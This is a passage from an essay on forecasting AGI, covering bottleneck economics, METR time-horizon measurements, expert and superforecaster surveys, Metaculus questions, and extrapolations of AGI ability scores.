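Michael Kremer set out an influential version of the idea in 1993 in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest. If a project requires ten tasks, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time at eight of them and 50% of the time at the other two, it completes 23% of projects. Raising its success rate on the eight to 100% increases this to only 25%, while raising its rate on the other two to 90% increases it to 75%.

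Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the same reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Their formula for combining tasks has the same form as Fourati's generalized mean with a negative p, so the weakest inputs count most. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that remain hard to improve, even if machines do most tasks almost for free. They expect those tasks to take up a growing share of spending, as health care and education have done while manufactured goods became cheaper.

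This is a reason not to treat the share of tasks automated as the share of progress made toward AGI, but it doesn't imply that the last tasks will remain unautomated for long. Firms also redesign work around bottlenecks. A homeowner might film the house with a phone, and the AI could write its report from the video. If that worked, automating the last fifth of the job would matter more than automating the first four-fifths, because the AI could then do surveys without a surveyor.

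### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

The best argument for using time horizons to measure gradual progress is that most benchmarks are useful only briefly. Models fail almost everything on a new test, then pass almost everything a year or two later, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. METR has skipped some releases, but its time horizons cover models from GPT-2 (about two seconds) to Astra (about a week), in a unit that anyone can understand. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

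METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to tasks beyond software, including self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential growth across domains, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single model could therefore have a horizon of a week in programming and of minutes in another domain, so "Astra's horizon is a week" applies only to software and related technical work.

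The main objection is that the tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, and METR itself calls them much "cleaner" than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on sixteen signs of messiness, such as whether a mistake could be undone and whether the situation changed while the agent was working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on tidy ones, so messiness seemed to shorten the time horizon without slowing its growth. Even the messiest tasks were tidier than most jobs, which limits how far one can rely on that finding.

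METR then compared automatic scoring with human review. In August 2025 it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automated tests on 38% of the tasks, and the automatic score counted those as finished. But when people reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, none of it was ready to use as it stood. Typical faults were missing documentation and inadequate tests. The model is old, and its work still had some value, because fixing the code that had passed would have taken less than half an hour on average.

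*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures from OpenAI for its own research staff. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which would put the 50% horizon at OpenAI at around two or three hours, not a week. Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A project that needed one of each would succeed about 20% of the time if the results were independent.

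*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. The extrapolation gives the best models at the start of September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gaps to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

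Part of the gap comes from how the two kinds of horizon are measured. METR times people who have never seen the project, who take longer than an employee who knows it well, so the same work counts as a longer task. Some requests at a real company are also impossible, because the data don't exist or the idea doesn't work. If 15% are like that, a perfect worker would succeed only 85% of the time, and a system would have to complete 94% of the feasible requests to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as a possible objection, could shorten an 80% horizon drastically, but they have much less effect at 50%, where OpenAI's figure is still far below a week.

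Work that cannot be scored automatically may be the more lasting difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that in one such task from METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

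Running a business constantly requires this kind of judgment. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops lose money, and one shop is only an anecdote, but paying the rent isn't a long or technically difficult task. A time horizon measured on programming problems doesn't predict such failures.

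There are also signs that models are getting better at asking for missing information. In a demonstration that Huxiu describes, someone changing careers wanted a job-hunting website. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 13 minutes and delivered one without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Astra asks the right question, but a benchmark with complete instructions wouldn't measure this ability at all.

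METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer with little background knowledge. After six months, an employee knows which client pays late and why the last redesign failed, and can do in an hour what once took a day. An agent that starts every task without this kind of knowledge could have a time horizon of a month and still lack much of what makes an experienced employee valuable.

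## Can forecasts of AGI be drawn from partial progress?

AI systems' test scores and the length of tasks they can complete have both risen quickly. Forecasters can extend either trend to predict when AGI will arrive, but they must first choose what score or task length would count as AGI, and that choice can move the predicted date by decades.

### How the definition changes the date

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to two questions that seem almost identical. One was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other was when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not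 whether anyone would adopt it.

The combined forecasts gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 and be able to do every job by 2116. That gap makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that beats people at every task should already be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. People given the occupations question had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually switch to machines. The wording of the question also affected the answers. People asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% put the every-task milestone 17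 years away, while answers from people asked for the chance by a given year implied 34 years.

A newer survey, from April and May 2026, used a more detailed definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
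- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast whether more than half its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

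The experts' 50% chance by 2050 assumes that AGI happens at all, which they considered 80% likely. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. An overall chance of 50% would require a conditional chance of 62.5%, which the experts' forecasts reach somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

Company leaders give much nearer dates, and Huang thinks AGI is already here. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, expected AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

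These people know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and they also gain more from optimistic forecasts. But part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. A system could make Nobel-level discoveries in physics and biology and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition because its paralegal work was mediocre. In a 2023 interview quoted in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Amodei was asked when something roughly human-level would arrive and said, "It depends on the thresholds." He estimated two or three years for a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation.

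Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has separate questions for easier and harder versions of AGI. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass several tests. According to The Decoder, these include solving the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain how it works. Meeting these requirements takes far less than outperforming top professionals in every office job. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), adds robotics.

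A 2026 listing by Metaculus gives a median of September 2027 for the easier question, on weak AGI, and November 2030 for the harder one, on general AI. A third question, on the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, has a median of 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, although a superintelligence would surely be general. Different people answered each question, and medians don't have to add up, but the mismatch is still a reason to avoid combining dates that belong to different definitions.

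### Twenty years of progress, extended for centuries

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, tried to forecast human-level AI from partial progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with about twenty years in a field of AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. He asked them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because researchers looking back might otherwise pick out the areas that had gone well.

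Dividing 20 years by the share of the distance covered in that time gives the total time a field would need at a constant rate. A field that covered 5% would need 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years in all, of which 380 would remain. The table applies this to some of the answers Hanson collected.

| Researcher and year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
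| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | After 3990 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Before 1993 |

Hanson himself estimated 5 to 10%, and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away "at current rates of progress", and perhaps many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a date from each of about fifteen answers and found a median of 2392.

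The forecast for language has failed badly. Cardie's answer was among the most optimistic, and it still implied 80 more years. Twelve years later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. No reasonable choice of test would account for an error that large, though researchers in 1993 might have chosen a different test. The forecast for AI as a whole is harder to judge, because it could still be right about robotic grasping or other fields that lag behind.

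Hanson's forecast was for current rates of progress, and the rate changed. But the method is useful only if the rate stays roughly constant, and there was a reason to expect it not to. Suppose savings of $1,000 double every year and the goal is $1,024,000. After seven years, the savings are $128,000, or 12.5% of the goal. A straight-line forecast would put the goal another 49 years away, but with continued doubling it takes only three.

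AI research may be similar because the computing power available to it has grown exponentially. If that power increased a thousandfold during the 20 years a researcher was describing, continuing "at current rates" for another 372 years would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶. Human-level AI almost certainly needs far less than that. If so, either the estimates of progress were too low or the later percentage points had to come much faster than the early ones.

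AI Impacts used the same method on 107 answers from its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got a median of 2056. Answers from the eight people who had spent at least 20 years in their field implied 2162, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 2044. Newcomers may have averaged over only the fast years, if most progress was recent, and they may also have overrated the progress they had seen. Either way, the forecast depends on which past period one extrapolates from. The method also assumes a constant rate of progress, though about two-thirds of respondents thought progress was accelerating.

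The method also requires a rule for combining fields. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level. If AGI requires human-level performance in nearly every field, the forecast date is later. AGI could also depend on a field that nobody has started working on yet.

### Extending the AGI score

The same arithmetic gives a much earlier date when applied to the AGI score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 57%. That is a gain of 30 points in about 29 months, or just over one point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, and the score would reach 100% around the start of 2029.

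Extending each of the ten abilities separately gives a different answer.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | August 2026 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | March 2027 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | January 2028 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | March 2029 |
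| Working memory | 2 | 4 | November 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |

On these lines, the total is only about 74% at the start of 2029, and it stops rising permanently at 77% in 2032. The two calculations use the same twenty scores but different assumptions.

Extrapolating the total score in a straight line treats all points as interchangeable. Ten of the 30 points gained came from reading, writing and mathematics, where GPT-5 already has full marks. For the total to keep rising at the same rate, the other abilities would have to improve 50% faster than before. Extrapolating this way also assumes that the remaining points are no harder to gain than the earlier ones, many of which came from giving the model any ability to process images and sound. Under Fourati's stricter area score, which replaces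 the ordinary average, the rise is from 7% to about 23%, and the line doesn't reach 100% until about 2037.

Extrapolating each ability separately means assuming that abilities that haven't improved never will, which is just as doubtful. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and its predecessors would presumably have done no better, so anyone extrapolating in a straight line in 2023 would have predicted that models would never learn to reason, yet GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10. We can infer from a flat trend that earlier methods didn't help, but not whether someone is about to find one that does.

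Adam Khoja, who co-authored the AGI score, and Hiscott try to answer that question by examining each gap. They sort the remaining work into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and rarer changes on the scale of the transformer. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, scores rose from 43.8% for a model of May 2024 to 70.8% for GPT-5, compared with 88.9% for people.

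Their evidence also casts doubt on one "never" in the table. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual quiz, which lowered its score for memory retrieval, but Anthropic's models invented answers far less often. The lack of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was therefore partly specific to OpenAI's models.

The exception is memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a standard breakthrough because current models stop learning once training ends. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

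A straight line through the total scores reaches 95% in September 2028, close to the end of 2028, by which Khoja gives even odds of a model passing that mark. This agreement gives the line little support, because Khoja's forecast depends on somebody making a discovery. His figures imply that if no model has passed 95% by the end of 2028, there is a 60% chance that one will in the next two years (30 of the remaining 50 percentage points). Someone who thinks lasting memory is a harder problem could accept all the evidence on vision and hearing and still expect a much later date.

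### How reliable are the methods?

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organization. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked it. They found that surveys, forecasting websites and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates, but that no method had a track record on AGI, since forecasts of AGI can't be scored until it arrives.

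| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Respondents know the technology | Answers change with the wording, and knowing AI is not the same as being good at forecasting |
| Forecasting websites and markets | They react quickly and do well on clear, short-term questions | They need a target that someone can check, which tends to be easier than AGI |
| Models based on computing power | They state their assumptions | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
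| Extending trends | It starts from measurements | It can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau |

The shared movement toward earlier dates is weaker evidence if the forecasters influence one another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Moore's law began as an observation about the number of components on a chip and became a schedule that the industry worked to meet. A widely believed date for AGI might likewise attract the money needed to meet it.

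They also discuss uneven abilities, which undermine any forecast based on the percentage of domains covered. If a system beats people in 80% of domains, they write, AGI could be near or still a long way off, depending on how hard the other 20% is.

The review mixes up two definitions. In one passage, it says researchers expected machines by 2047 that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, but that definition comes from an older survey. The 2047 forecast was for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Because that is much harder, a reader who relied on the passage would think the researchers were more pessimistic than they were.

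### The case for following the trend

Forecasts of narrower milestones can already be scored. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's predictions and found that researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late. At least one later forecast now looks far too cautious. The forecast in the 2023 survey was that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years. Only three years after the survey, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Claude's proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge had guided the approach.

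Measured trends are harder to dismiss than surprising ideas about the future. In April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

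But this also shows how much a forecast depends on choosing the right trend. At the older rate, doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours would become about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which is almost exactly what the experts forecast. At the newer rate that METR found for the 50% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, it would become about 7.5 hours. The panel's forecast was too low because the trend had become steeper, not because the panel ignored it.

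Forecasters seem to have the same difficulty with AGI itself. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the AGI dates that a group of people regularly publish. During 2025, only Todd moved his date earlier, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The comparison assumes that by AGI they all mean roughly the automation of most purely cognitive work, which FutureSearch (2026) admits is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

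Progress has surprised sceptics too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argued that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress, while several years without one would show that progress was slow. GPT-6 had reached 95% by September 2026. The essay also said that no score on that test would prove a system was AGI, which is still true.

### Why the trend could bend

A trend can fail because whatever was driving it runs out. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out that steady improvement has required exponential growth in investment and the number of researchers, and expects this growth to meet bottlenecks around 2030. Spending that triples every year grows from $1 billion to $81 billion in four years and $729 billion in six. 80,000 Hours concludes, with some simplification, that either AGI will arrive by about 2030 or progress will slow considerably.

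If that is right, a single median date can mislead. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving by 2031 and otherwise expects it in the 2050s or later. The median would fall in the 2050s, but a government that planned for the 2050s would have a 45% chance of being decades late.

Progress could also accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. If 40 points remain on some scale and researchers gain a constant 10 a year, they need four years. If AI makes research 50% faster each year, they gain 10 points, then 15, then 22.5, and finish in about two years and eight months. But if each year's points also take 50% more work than the previous year's, the two effects cancel and researchers again need four years. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about automation in AI companies, which might speed up progress or might be needed just to maintain the current pace.

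Speeding up other steps also doesn't help much if one necessary step can't go faster. Testing whether a system remembers what it learned over a year of work takes a year, unless someone finds a reliable substitute. And if the last 10 points need an idea nobody has had, faster experiments make it more likely that someone will have it soon, but we still can't predict when.

The AI Futures Project tries to include this feedback in its forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that estimates when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much more computing, or equivalent improvement in methods, this will take. The latest version gives slightly earlier dates than the previous one. The milestone has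 the advantages of being narrower than AGI and recognizable to a company. But extending the time-horizon curve doesn't show how long a horizon on tidy programming tasks an AI would need before it could replace engineers on messy ones, so forecasters still have to judge that themselves.
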